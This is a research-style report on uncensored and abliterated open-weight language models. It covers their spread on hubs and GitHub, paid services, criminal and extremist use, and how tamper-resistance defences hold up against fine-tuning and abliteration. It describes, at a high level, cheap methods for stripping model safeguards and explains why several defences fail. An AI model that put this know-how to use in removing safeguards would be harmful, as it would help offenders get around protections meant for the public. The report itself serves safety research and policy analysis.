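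Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, but it depends on users to report problems. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a person who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. The site then opens a public discussion. The people most likely to find an uncensored model are those searching for one, and they have little reason to report it.

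Lin and colleagues found that 1,916 of the models they studied, or 16.5 percent, had the tag "Not For All Audiences". They assume Hugging Face had identified these models as violating its policy, which is probably wrong for many of them. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the tag can go in the metadata of a repository's model card, which the maker normally writes. A maker of erotic role-play models may add it voluntarily, as a warning or an advertisement.

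The tag also restricts very little. Hugging Face explains that visitors to a tagged page see a warning but can click through to view the repository as normal, and that users can turn the warning off in their settings. The 16.5 percent therefore measures only how many models had a content warning, not how many Hugging Face had examined or how many violations it had missed.

Enforcement can be uneven. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as abliterated for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same developer still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions, and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. The developer claimed the remaining GLM-5.3 refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. If its weights resemble those of the deleted model, the removal made little difference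 to what people could download.

Advertising alone probably doesn't explain why Hugging Face removed one of these models and kept the others, because other developers' models stayed online even though their pages advertised them for cyberattacks. The page of one GLM-5.3 derivative said it was built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware, keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) and password-guessing tools. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it treated the models differently. Moderators may have acted on a complaint about one model and received none about the rest.

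### Applications built on uncensored models

Applications are better evidence of use than models are, because developers usually publish descriptions of the applications they build. Three samples of applications exist, but the researchers defined "malicious" differently. The categories in the first row overlap.

| Sample | Applications | Erotic role-play or stories | Hacking or security | Judged malicious |
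|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 52 | At least 37 | 10 | 43 |
| GitHub, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 229 | 14 | None judged malicious | 14 |
| GitHub, 10a Labs | 1,643 | 92 | 266 | 411 |

10a Labs classed 25 percent of the GitHub applications it studied as "explicitly malicious". A language model assigned the labels and nobody checked them, a weakness this figure shares with 10a Labs' model counts. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include legal erotic fiction. 10a Labs classed the other 75 percent as "ambiguous" and apparently had no category for harmless applications, although 16 percent of the total process documents and 37 percent are general chatbots.

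The security tools, malware generators and erotic applications in the 10a Labs sample add up to 358. Even if all of them were classified as malicious, at least 53 of the 411 applications with that label must come from other categories, such as general chatbots. Without examples, it is hard to tell whether these were fraud tools or the classifier's mistakes.

Two security specialists reviewed the smaller GitHub sample by hand for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They judged 14 of the 229 applications (6 percent) to be malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling, and most of the others to be benign. Hacking tools may have become more common between the two studies, which would explain part of the difference between 6 and 25 percent. But the lower figure is better supported, because people read the code and agreed on the labels.

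Most of these projects seem to have few users. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars in total (users give stars to projects they like), an average of seven each. The average for role-play and storytelling applications is below four. But 110 projects connect an uncensored model to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with it without installing anything, and star counts don't measure this use.

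The number of new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before Heretic's release raised the output of uncensored models, so Heretic can't have started the increase. 10a Labs credits Ollama, which 43 percent of the projects mention in their documentation, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powers 30 percent of the applications, largely because Ollama's registry offers it by default, so developers apparently choose what is easy to install. But people were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, and the study does not compare these applications with ones that use ordinary models.

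GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* forbids projects that promote or support the use of AI for child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub judges a project in context, including how its developer configures and markets it. A plain chat program that uses an uncensored model doesn't break these rules.

The 52 websites look very different from the GitHub projects. Lin and colleagues started with 853 sites that advertised uncensored services, narrowed them to 188, and identified the models behind 65 by reading settings pages and user discussions and examining network traffic. Of the final 52, 37 offer erotic role-play, 15 offer uncensored chat, 10 offer help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offer erotic stories. Two of the seven directories searched list only adult chatbots, so the sample overstates the share of role-play.

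One role-play site, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users on its discussion server and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts that reported paying, a lower limit on the number of subscribers. The site's developers had renamed quantized copies of two uncensored models, which hid the models' origin from users. Muah.AI has also hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, according to reports the researchers cite. The site banned such prompts and began to remove them, but some users wrote new ones that implied the same thing.

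Many sites ignore the models' licences. Of the 98 uncensored models behind the 52 sites, 25 have licences that don't permit commercial use, and 25 of the 52 sites use at least one of these models. Licences that forbid harmful uses are unlikely to influence such sites more.

The model descriptions also point to role-play and general chat. Of the 11,598 models, 5,056 are advertised for general uncensored content, 3,446 for erotic role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. These categories overlap and are based on keywords the makers chose. The keywords show what makers expect people to want, but a person can still use a role-play model to write a scam email.

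### Companies that sell access

Some companies run uncensored models on their own servers and charge for access, but this was rare in 2025. Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models on many companies' servers, and found one uncensored model among 529.

Venice.ai is the most commercially developed service in the 10a Labs survey. It offers 144 models, including mainstream ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also paid the creator of a well-known family of uncensored models to modify a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model by fine-tuning it and editing its weights directly. Venice reports that the modified model refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its main uncensored model and $0.50 for its role-play model.

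Venice uses the same tools as hobbyists and works with the same people. After the commissioned model became public, community accounts published 73 repackaged copies of it. Venice also sells access to a version of GLM 4.7 Flash modified with Heretic. On GitHub, 77 projects use Venice's service or the commissioned model. They include chatbots, coding assistants and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

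A newer company, Abliteration, says its purpose is security work. Its model abliterated-model-large-v2, released at the end of August 2026, is GLM-5.3 with the refusals edited out. The company intends the model for offensive hacking, red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and testing AI agents, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (商傳媒, 2026). It appears to be targeting developers who find mainstream models too cautious. The service costs $20 a month, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026).

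The service still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and it offers no images or video. The company can enforce these limits because it runs the model itself. But hosting also lets customers use models that are too large to run on their own computers, which downloading alone would not.

Critics object mainly to the lack of oversight. 商傳媒 quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, who finds it shocking that a US company can commercialise dangerous capabilities with no regulation. The investor and podcaster Ejaaz Ahamadeen warns of a grey market in which companies buy "jailbroken" models. The US government's voluntary pre-release safety checks don't cover open-weight models, and no federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards.

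Neither objection concerns whether customers use the service for its stated purpose. Abliteration could answer that better than any hub, because it can see its customers' requests, but no usage figures are public. Security testers do need models that will attack a system, but criminals can claim to be security testers when they sign up.

### Reasons people give for using uncensored models

Ordinary models sometimes refuse legitimate work. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the safeguards of American models got in the way while Hugging Face was defending itself against an attack by autonomous AI agents, so it turned to a Chinese model. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need uncensored models, because a company in that position may only need a model whose developer trained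 it to refuse less.

Other possible professional uses include catching offenders and researching security flaws. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. These examples come from experts describing what people could do, and NPR gives no figures for how many do it.

In the same report, Weidmann gives a political reason, objecting that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable to ask and saying that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also argues that existing power structures would become permanent if only powerful organisations had unrestricted models. This argument doesn't depend on how many users have good intentions, but it rests on the assumption that refusals are mostly a way to control ideas. That assumption fits a question about politics better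 than a request for ransomware.

Weidmann also claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, according to 商傳媒's *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型* (2026), a summary of Stokel-Walker's article. The available evidence doesn't support this, since models and websites are advertised far more often for erotic role-play and general chat than for any kind of research. Most of that use is legal and probably harmless, so Weidmann may still be right that few users are criminals.

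The experts in that article disagree about the balance of benefits and risks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that uncensored models help defenders investigate weaknesses, but calls them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Woodward's main concern is mass distribution. A determined criminal could remove the safeguards anyway, but most people who might misuse a model are less determined. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, feels "a bit torn" and would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all of their protections.

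### Use by criminals and extremists

Laboratory tests show that uncensored models will help with crimes, but they do not show whether criminals use them. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies extremists' use of technology, tested 27 models in 2026 on requests related to terrorism. Two were uncensored community models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

The same organisation also records real incidents, and by July 2026 it had listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. They involved at least 11 tools, and more than 70 people died. These figures cover all kinds of AI, including ordinary chatbots, so they don't show that an uncensored model contributed to any of the deaths. They may also be too low, because many cases become public only through an arrest or trial.

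Evidence that specifically mentions uncensored models is anecdotal. According to the Counter Extremism Project, cited by NPR, a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The claim might be a boast, and the report doesn't identify the model. Hunter worries less about the information such models provide than about their enthusiastic tone. In demonstrations, some abliterated models' responses cheerfully praised plans for a bombing, which could encourage an isolated person to go further.

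An uncensored model is attractive to terrorists because it is cheap and works offline, and no company can see the conversation or close the account. But people planning violence may not need one. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, mostly of models with their safeguards intact, the compliance rate was 17 percent when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when it gave research as the purpose. For someone who already uses a chatbot, rewording a question is easier than installing another model.

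The evidence from organised cybercrime is clearer. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings, which mentioned 61 models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications, including WormGPT. The advertised purposes were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, and some may charge for a product that doesn't work, so the listings are better evidence of demand than of successful attacks.

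10a Labs describes one GitHub user who maintains a "master hacker" chatbot with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25. Both run on the same ready-made uncensored model. The user supplied the prompts, the interface and the connections to other software, but did not change the weights. It is unknown whether anyone has used either tool in an attack.

### Whether offenders modify models themselves

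In the other 12 forum listings, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to paid services such as WormGPT. They shared scripts and recommended 60 existing uncensored models. One guide listed four models, two of them already converted to GGUF. Neither these users nor their readers needed to know how to modify a model, only how to run one.

Most of the websites also used models that other people had made. A few companies trained their own models for hacking or erotic fiction, but the model that appeared on the most sites, 18 of the 52, came from a hobbyist's public repository. The developers of Muah.AI didn't even quantize their models themselves. WormGPT was reportedly based on GPT-J, which wasn't trained to refuse requests, so its sellers would have had no refusals to remove.

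At least one exchange on a cybercrime forum suggests that some offenders may modify models themselves. A user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic, according to research by Alice that NPR reports. The exchange doesn't show that the first user followed the advice, but it is plausible, since running Heretic takes little more skill than installing a model. Heretic is most useful to an offender who wants to use a new model before anyone has published an uncensored version, or a model whose uncensored copies a hub has removed.

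Offenders who make sexual images often train their own adapters, because a public model can't depict a particular private person. Someone who wants a phishing email can use any capable uncensored model as is.

Researchers' methods also bias the evidence towards ready-made models. Lin and colleagues searched the forums for the names of models they had found on Hugging Face, and both GitHub surveys relied largely on model names too. An offender who uncensored a model privately and gave it a new name, or no name, would not appear in any of these results. The documented offenders mostly downloaded models that others had made, but a skilled group working alone could easily have escaped notice.

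## The attackers that safeguard research assumes

Skilled groups that modify models in private leave few traces, so researchers who test safeguards have to make assumptions about attackers, and these vary widely. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered dangerous biology out of their models' training text, assume an attacker who tries to train the knowledge back in. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing whether models keep their refusals after modification, assumes an attacker who has all the weights and tries many attacks.

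*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker is a well-funded expert team. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, played this role themselves and made gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. At the other extreme, *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes a person with one graphics card, about 100 harmful examples and no way to remove a protected part of the model.

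| | O'Brien and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Restore filtered biology knowledge | Get harmful answers from a model that stays useful | Maximise ability in biology and hacking | Remove refusals and keep other abilities |
| Methods | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, changes to activations, documents in the prompt | Eight kinds of fine-tuning, one attack on the model's internal form of the prompt | Mainly reinforcement learning, with a web browser or terminal | Ordinary fine-tuning of the unprotected weights |
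| Data | 24,453 documents | 1,350 examples | Public, internal and machine-written biology data; 264 hacking challenges | About 100 harmful examples |
| Steps or compute | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Up to 1,024 steps, with 40 attempts per fine-tuning attack | Seven-figure dollar budget | One card with 80 GB of memory |
| Skill | Able to run fine-tuning | Able to run an automated search for good settings | Expert, but unable to train such a model from scratch | Full control of ordinary fine-tuning |
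| Excluded or untested | Longer training, real weapons data | Direct editing of refusals | Restoring the filtered documents by further pretraining | Deleting, bypassing, replacing or retraining the protected part |

### What counts as a successful attack

O'Brien and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model can answer questions about weapons-related biology. The questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The models have had no chat training, so an attacker has no refusals to remove.

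The attacker in TamperBench wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still good at other things. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues look for the settings c that

maximise H(c), subject to U(c) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

H is the harmfulness of the model's answers, U is its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and U₀ is that score before the attack. A model that started at 45 percent must still score at least 40.5 percent after the attack. When the researchers dropped this condition, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored only 18 percent, down from 59 percent. Such a model agrees to harmful requests but probably can't give much practical help with them.

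Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its other abilities largely intact. Most of their effort went into making the model more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on competition challenges.

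They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the level of risk that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

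A model can withstand one of these attackers and fail against another. If a hobbyist removes the refusals from a model trained on filtered text, the model still lacks the knowledge that was filtered out. It would fail TamperBench but might still pass the test that O'Brien and colleagues use. "Tamper-resistant" therefore means little unless researchers also state what the attacker was trying to do.

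### Steps, examples and money

Researchers often measure an attacker's effort in training steps. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and updates the weights once. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, with 16 passages in each batch, took about 17 hours on two H200 data-centre GPUs, or about 34 GPU-hours. Renting the GPUs at $2 to $5 an hour each would cost about $70 to $170.

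O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost its creators more than $200,000. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to build something similar. Dangerous material could be harder to obtain than their harmless substitute, but they note that little is known about how the effort of collecting such data relates to its effect on a model.

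They also list the largest attacks in ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to recover biology knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The longest run in each study ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, with a median of about 450, and four studies stopped at 20 steps or fewer. The number of different examples ranged from 2 to 54,258.

Steps alone are a poor measure because batch sizes differ. Łucki and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with one example per step, so the model processed 3,000 examples. Tamirisa and colleagues ran only 500 steps, but with batches of up to 128, so the model could have processed 64,000. By the same calculation, the model in the *Deep Ignorance* attack processed 160,000. That attack used more than three times as many steps as any of the earlier attacks, but only 2.5 times as many examples. The comparison of examples is rough because a study's largest batch and its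 longest run may come from different experiments.

Some budgets in this list are small because the researchers set out to break a defence, and if it failed after 15 steps they had no reason to continue. Such budgets don't necessarily mean that the researchers assumed a weak attacker. But when a defence survives a short attack, that is only weak evidence that it would survive longer training.

Hossain and colleagues assume a persistent attacker. Each fine-tuning attack runs for at most 1,024 steps, but an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that meets the condition on usefulness. With only one attempt, an attack may fail because its settings were badly chosen, not because the defence worked. People who modify models in practice also try repeatedly, and programs such as Heretic automate the search.

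Wallace and colleagues assume a budget of seven figures in US dollars, which is close to what the original model cost to train. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, which would cost roughly $4 million to $10 million at the same rental prices. The budget limit alone therefore hardly explains why the assumed attacker couldn't train such a model from scratch. The attacker must also lack the expertise and the data, and be unable to pay for the failed experiments that come before a successful run. Wallace and colleagues don't report how many steps or examples their own attack used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the assumed budget it would have used.

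### What the threat models leave out

*Gradient Immunity* has the most restrictive assumptions, which follow from how the defence works. Huang and colleagues insert a gate after the model's last layer. During fine-tuning, the correction from each example travels backwards through the network, and the gate stops it if the example resembles known harmful ones. To decide, it calculates:

r = ‖hW‖ ÷ ‖h‖

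Here h is the list of activations that reaches the gate, W is a fixed matrix that erases the directions used by known harmful examples, and double bars denote length. If r is below a threshold, the earlier layers learn nothing from the example. Suppose there are two activations and the known harmful examples all lie along the first, so W erases the first and keeps the second. An example at (5, 0.1) has r of about 0.02, and one at (3, 4) has r of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.1, the gate stops the earlier layers from learning from the example at (5, 0.1) but not from the one at (3, 4).

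Another component cancels the gate's effect on the model's answers, so the protected model responds almost exactly as the original did. But this also means that anyone who deleted both components would have a working, unprotected model. Huang and colleagues exclude this attack by assuming that the developer has encrypted the components, fused them with neighbouring calculations or otherwise made them hard to remove. They discuss fusion in theory but don't present a finished version.

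They argue that removal would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, and that an attacker with that much more to spend could train a separate harmful model anyway. The first point depends on the fusion working. Users of an ordinary open-weight release hold every weight and choose the software that runs them, so deleting a separate component could take fewer resources than fine-tuning.

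The experiments also assume that the developer has seen the attacker's data. In the main tests, the attacker trains on harmful examples that the researchers already used to build the gate or set its threshold. A real attacker could write new examples or choose a different subject. The gate acts only on corrections during training, so it offers no obvious protection against abliteration, which involves no training. Huang and colleagues claim protection only against low-budget fine-tuning on examples with answers.

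In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues mention abliteration as one of the methods that make tampering easier, but none of the nine attacks they test edits refusals directly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that models trained to resist fine-tuning are still vulnerable to abliteration, which is probably now the most common way to make an uncensored model. Casper and colleagues find that researchers have mostly tested tamper resistance against fine-tuning, although merging, quantization and pruning (removing some of the weights) can also weaken safeguards.

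Some assumptions that the attacker is weak come from research on companies that fine-tune models for customers. Such a company can inspect the training data, so an attacker has to hide a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones. One earlier study used 2 percent harmful data for this reason. Hossain and colleagues used 100 percent in their version of the same attacks, because someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need to hide the harmful data. They also ran an attack with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, because the designers of several defences had assumed a weaker attacker.

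### What a threat model is for

Whether an assumed attacker is realistic depends on what the researchers want to find out. They may want a worst-case bound, a limit on what even a very capable attacker could achieve. They may instead want to know whether a safeguard makes an attack difficult or expensive enough to stop some people, or whether it survives ordinary modification by people who mean no harm.

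The gpt-oss study tries to set an upper limit on how dangerous a modified model could be. The behavior of most modifiers is almost irrelevant to that limit, since an expert team might succeed where thousands of hobbyists failed. A single modifier who did better than the researchers would disprove it. The study's assumed budget may also be less than a modifier could spend, because Cursor probably spent at least $9 million modifying Kimi K2.5, although its goal was to improve the model's coding rather than to make it dangerous.

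A test of this kind also can't prove that no stronger attack exists. It gives only a lower bound on what the worst attacker could do, as O'Brien and colleagues point out about their own attacks. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data were fairly small and contained no previously unknown software flaws, their model used simple tools, and they didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Their result is best read as an estimate of what a good team could do with gpt-oss in 2025.

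The estimate can also become outdated even if nobody modifies gpt-oss further. OpenAI gave considerable weight to how much the release would add to the abilities of existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. GLM-5.3 can now build complete software exploits, so finding that a new model adds little to existing ones is less reassuring than it was in August 2025.

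*Deep Ignorance* and *Gradient Immunity* are closer to tests of how much harder a safeguard makes an attack, so it matters how much money, data and skill people have. Removing refusals from a small model currently costs a few dollars, so a safeguard that resisted training on 100 harmful examples with one graphics card might stop people who would otherwise have used that method. But it would stop hardly anyone if they could switch to abliteration without extra money or effort. Researchers should therefore measure the resources required for the easiest attack that works, even if they designed their defence against a different one.

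Typical behaviour matters most when testing for accidental loss of safeguards, because the test should resemble what ordinary modifiers do. O'Brien and colleagues include fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles, and Hossain and colleagues include fine-tuning on harmless books, but many real modifiers train on conversations, role-play or code. Neither study tests quantizing or merging a protected model, although quantization's share of downloads has grown faster than that of any other modification.

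A safeguard against accidents can be worth having even if a determined attacker can remove it in an afternoon. But the problems of accidents and attacks overlap. O'Brien and colleagues note that if harmless fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, an attacker can use the same fine-tuning with exceptionally little effort, because it doesn't require finding harmful data.

### Whether one skilled uploader is enough

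Sharing can defeat a cost barrier, because everyone can download what one expert has made. The argument that one skilled uploader is enough has four premises:

1. At least one person can remove the safeguard or add the missing ability.
2. That person publishes the modified model.
3. Copies spread, and nobody can recall them all.
4. People who download a copy can use it to cause harm without special skill.

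If all four are true, it hardly matters how difficult the attack would be for an ordinary user. A simple calculation shows how strong the barrier would have to be. Suppose N people try, and each independently has a probability p of succeeding and publishing. The probability that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 1,000 people each have a 0.5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.3 percent. A barrier that makes success ten times less likely for everyone still leaves that probability at 39 percent, and one that makes it a hundred times less likely lowers it to 5 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a method can publish it. Heretic, for example, raised the chance of successful abliteration for everyone who used it.

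The argument is strong for refusals. About a thousand accounts have already published uncensored models, other people repackage them, and running one takes little skill. The fourth premise is clearly true for a task such as writing a scam message. To keep uncensored copies from ordinary users, a safeguard on refusals would have to stop nearly everyone who might publish one, including the most skilled, so the typical hobbyist is the wrong attacker to test against.

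The case is different when the model lacks a dangerous ability. Even with OpenAI's own training software, Wallace and colleagues improved gpt-oss only slightly at professional hacking challenges, within the margin of error. The model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. A skilled uploader with the same results would have had little to offer people who wanted to hack.

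Scarce data make the first premise less likely to be true. If only a few groups have the biology material needed to restore what a developer filtered out, N may be 20 rather than 1,000. With a probability of 1 percent each, P would be 18 percent. But once somebody has trained a model on the material and published the weights, other people can use the knowledge without the data, so the protection depends on the few who have the data not sharing the model.

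Many of them would have good reasons not to publish. A state weapons programme would give up an advantage, and a criminal group might attract the attention of the police. Responsible researchers also choose not to publish some of their work. OpenAI didn't release its maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that their filters had removed. People who publish abliterated models often believe they are doing something useful, but few experts in biological weapons are likely to think it useful to publish a model that explains how to make such weapons.

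Someone could also publish a dangerous ability without intending to. Wallace and colleagues point out that harmful skills can be a by-product of training for harmless ones, such as general science or computer security. A university group might fine-tune a model for virology and upload it with its refusals intact, and a hobbyist could then abliterate it. Neither would need both the expertise to make a dangerous model and the wish to publish one. This is probably the most serious objection to relying on experts' discretion, although no study cited here documents such a case in biology.

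The fourth premise can also fail. OpenAI's High threshold for biology comes close to testing it directly, because a model reaches that threshold if it would give a novice meaningful help. OpenAI concluded that the modified gpt-oss didn't reach it. A person may also need something that no uploader can supply in advance, such as an adapter for sexual images of a particular classmate. In that case, making training harder could protect people even if thousands of other adapters are available.

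An attacker can do harm with a modified model without ever publishing it. The number of copies on a hub and the fact that most offenders use ready-made models are irrelevant to the risk from such an attacker. A developer worried about a state or a well-funded criminal group has to ask what that group could achieve alone, as Wallace and colleagues did.

### Which developers report tampering tests

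Few developers publish tests of what happens when somebody deliberately modifies their models. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose language models in 2025, and examined the documentation of each one's most downloaded model or model family as of 15 October 2025. Only OpenAI reported such tests, for gpt-oss. The documentation for the other nine, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, didn't mention any.

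None of the ten mentioned training a model to resist tampering either. Six described choosing or filtering training data for safety, at lengths ranging from a sentence to a dedicated section. Casper and colleagues also checked image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes, and none of the models' developers reported tampering tests.

A developer may have run tests without publishing them, and practice may have changed since. For example, none of the ten reported releasing a model in stages, but Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 the following year. Still, in late 2025, only one of the most popular models had a published worst-case test.

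Many developers instead reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this useful but flawed, because attackers can change the model. OpenAI writes in its model card that tests should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", which leaves each developer to decide what is reasonable. OpenAI asked outside experts to comment on its method, and the card lists both the recommendations it followed and those it didn't.

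Few organisations could repeat OpenAI's study, which relied on the company's own training software and specialist data. But cost can't explain why simpler tests are missing. Hossain and colleagues have published their toolkit, and abliterating a small model is cheap. Any developer that can train a popular open-weight model can afford to test how it behaves after abliteration, the modification that hobbyists are most likely to make.

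## Tests of safeguards against the methods in use

Researchers have attacked several refusal-based safeguards with both fine-tuning and direct editing, and none withstood both. Filtering the pretraining data works better against fine-tuning, but it only keeps knowledge out of the model. None of these studies tested how merging or quantization affects a protected model.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

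Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method by Tamirisa and colleagues, rehearses the attack while the developer is still training the model. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for a few steps and measures how far the copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will prefer refusals more. In simplified form, training minimises:

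loss = average harm after the simulated attacks + λ × damage to ordinary abilities

Here λ sets how much priority the developer gives to the model's ordinary abilities. The training is meant to produce weights that are hard to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. But each rehearsed attack lasts only 4 to 16 steps in one replication, and a real attacker can fine-tune for thousands.

Another method, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's performance on ordinary tasks. It trains the weights so that the correction that makes harmful answers more likely points away from the one that improves ordinary answers. Suppose a model has two weights, the harmful correction is (1, 0) and the ordinary one is (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between them is −0.8, so each step towards harmful answers also moves the model 0.8 of a step backwards on ordinary tasks. An attacker who keeps fine-tuning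 should end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is too damaged to be useful.

Hossain and colleagues found little protection when they attacked such models with TamperBench. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, and all 21 models in their main test, including five that other researchers had protected, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. LoRA led to answers almost as harmful as those from full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82, so an attacker gives up little by using LoRA, which needs less computing power.

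TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before any attack, it also cut the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from about 45 percent to about 18 percent. Some of that drop came from answers that weren't in the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models with 8 billion parameters. For both chat models, four of the defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the unprotected version's. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' abilities and still left them harmful after an attack.

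The defences did better against TamperBench's weaker attack, which used shorter training and little harmful data. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, no version of Booster or TAR in the same experiment brought the score below 0.82. Booster might therefore help a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can inspect their data, but it would do little to protect a model that anyone can download.

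### Fine-tuning defences under direct editing

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested SEAM and TAR against abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using three collections of harmful requests. After abliteration, the unprotected model answered 85 to 97 percent of the requests, the SEAM version 73 to 96 percent, and the TAR version 26 to 62 percent.

These rates overstate how many requests a single uncensored model would answer. The researchers made 96 different edits and counted a request as answered if any of the edited models answered it, whereas someone who publishes an abliterated model normally has to choose one edit. When the researchers chose one edit in advance using separate requests, the SEAM version answered 58, 84 and 8 percent of the requests in the three collections. With five edits, the last figure rose to 90 percent, so the 8 percent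 was probably due to an unlucky choice of edit.

TAR's resistance is harder to judge. Abliteration had a 26 percent success rate in the study's main experiment and 83 percent in a later comparison, even though both used the same original model and the same collection of requests. TAR also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68 to 47 percent, so some of the model's apparent safety may be a loss of ability.

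The study proposes an added defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which rehearses abliteration in the way TAR rehearses fine-tuning. At each step, a program finds the layer where an edit would do most to release harmful answers, makes that edit and trains the model to be less harmful afterwards. The later comparison gives these success rates for attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Protection | Fine-tuning (%) | Abliteration (%) |
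|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART reduced the success of abliteration by a third and did nothing against fine-tuning. The combination has the best balance of the four, but after abliteration it still answers two thirds of harmful requests. ART can also make a model refuse harmless instructions. On a small Gemma model, it raised the rate of such refusals from zero to 11 percent.

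### Spreading or disguising the refusal signal

Abliteration depends on finding a refusal direction in a model's activations. Several defences aim to make this signal harder to find or remove.

One idea is to spread out a model's refusal signal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic. They fine-tuned three small chat models to give longer refusals, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. After abliteration, the retrained models refused 91 to 97 percent of harmful requests, compared with 14 to 21 percent for the ordinary versions.

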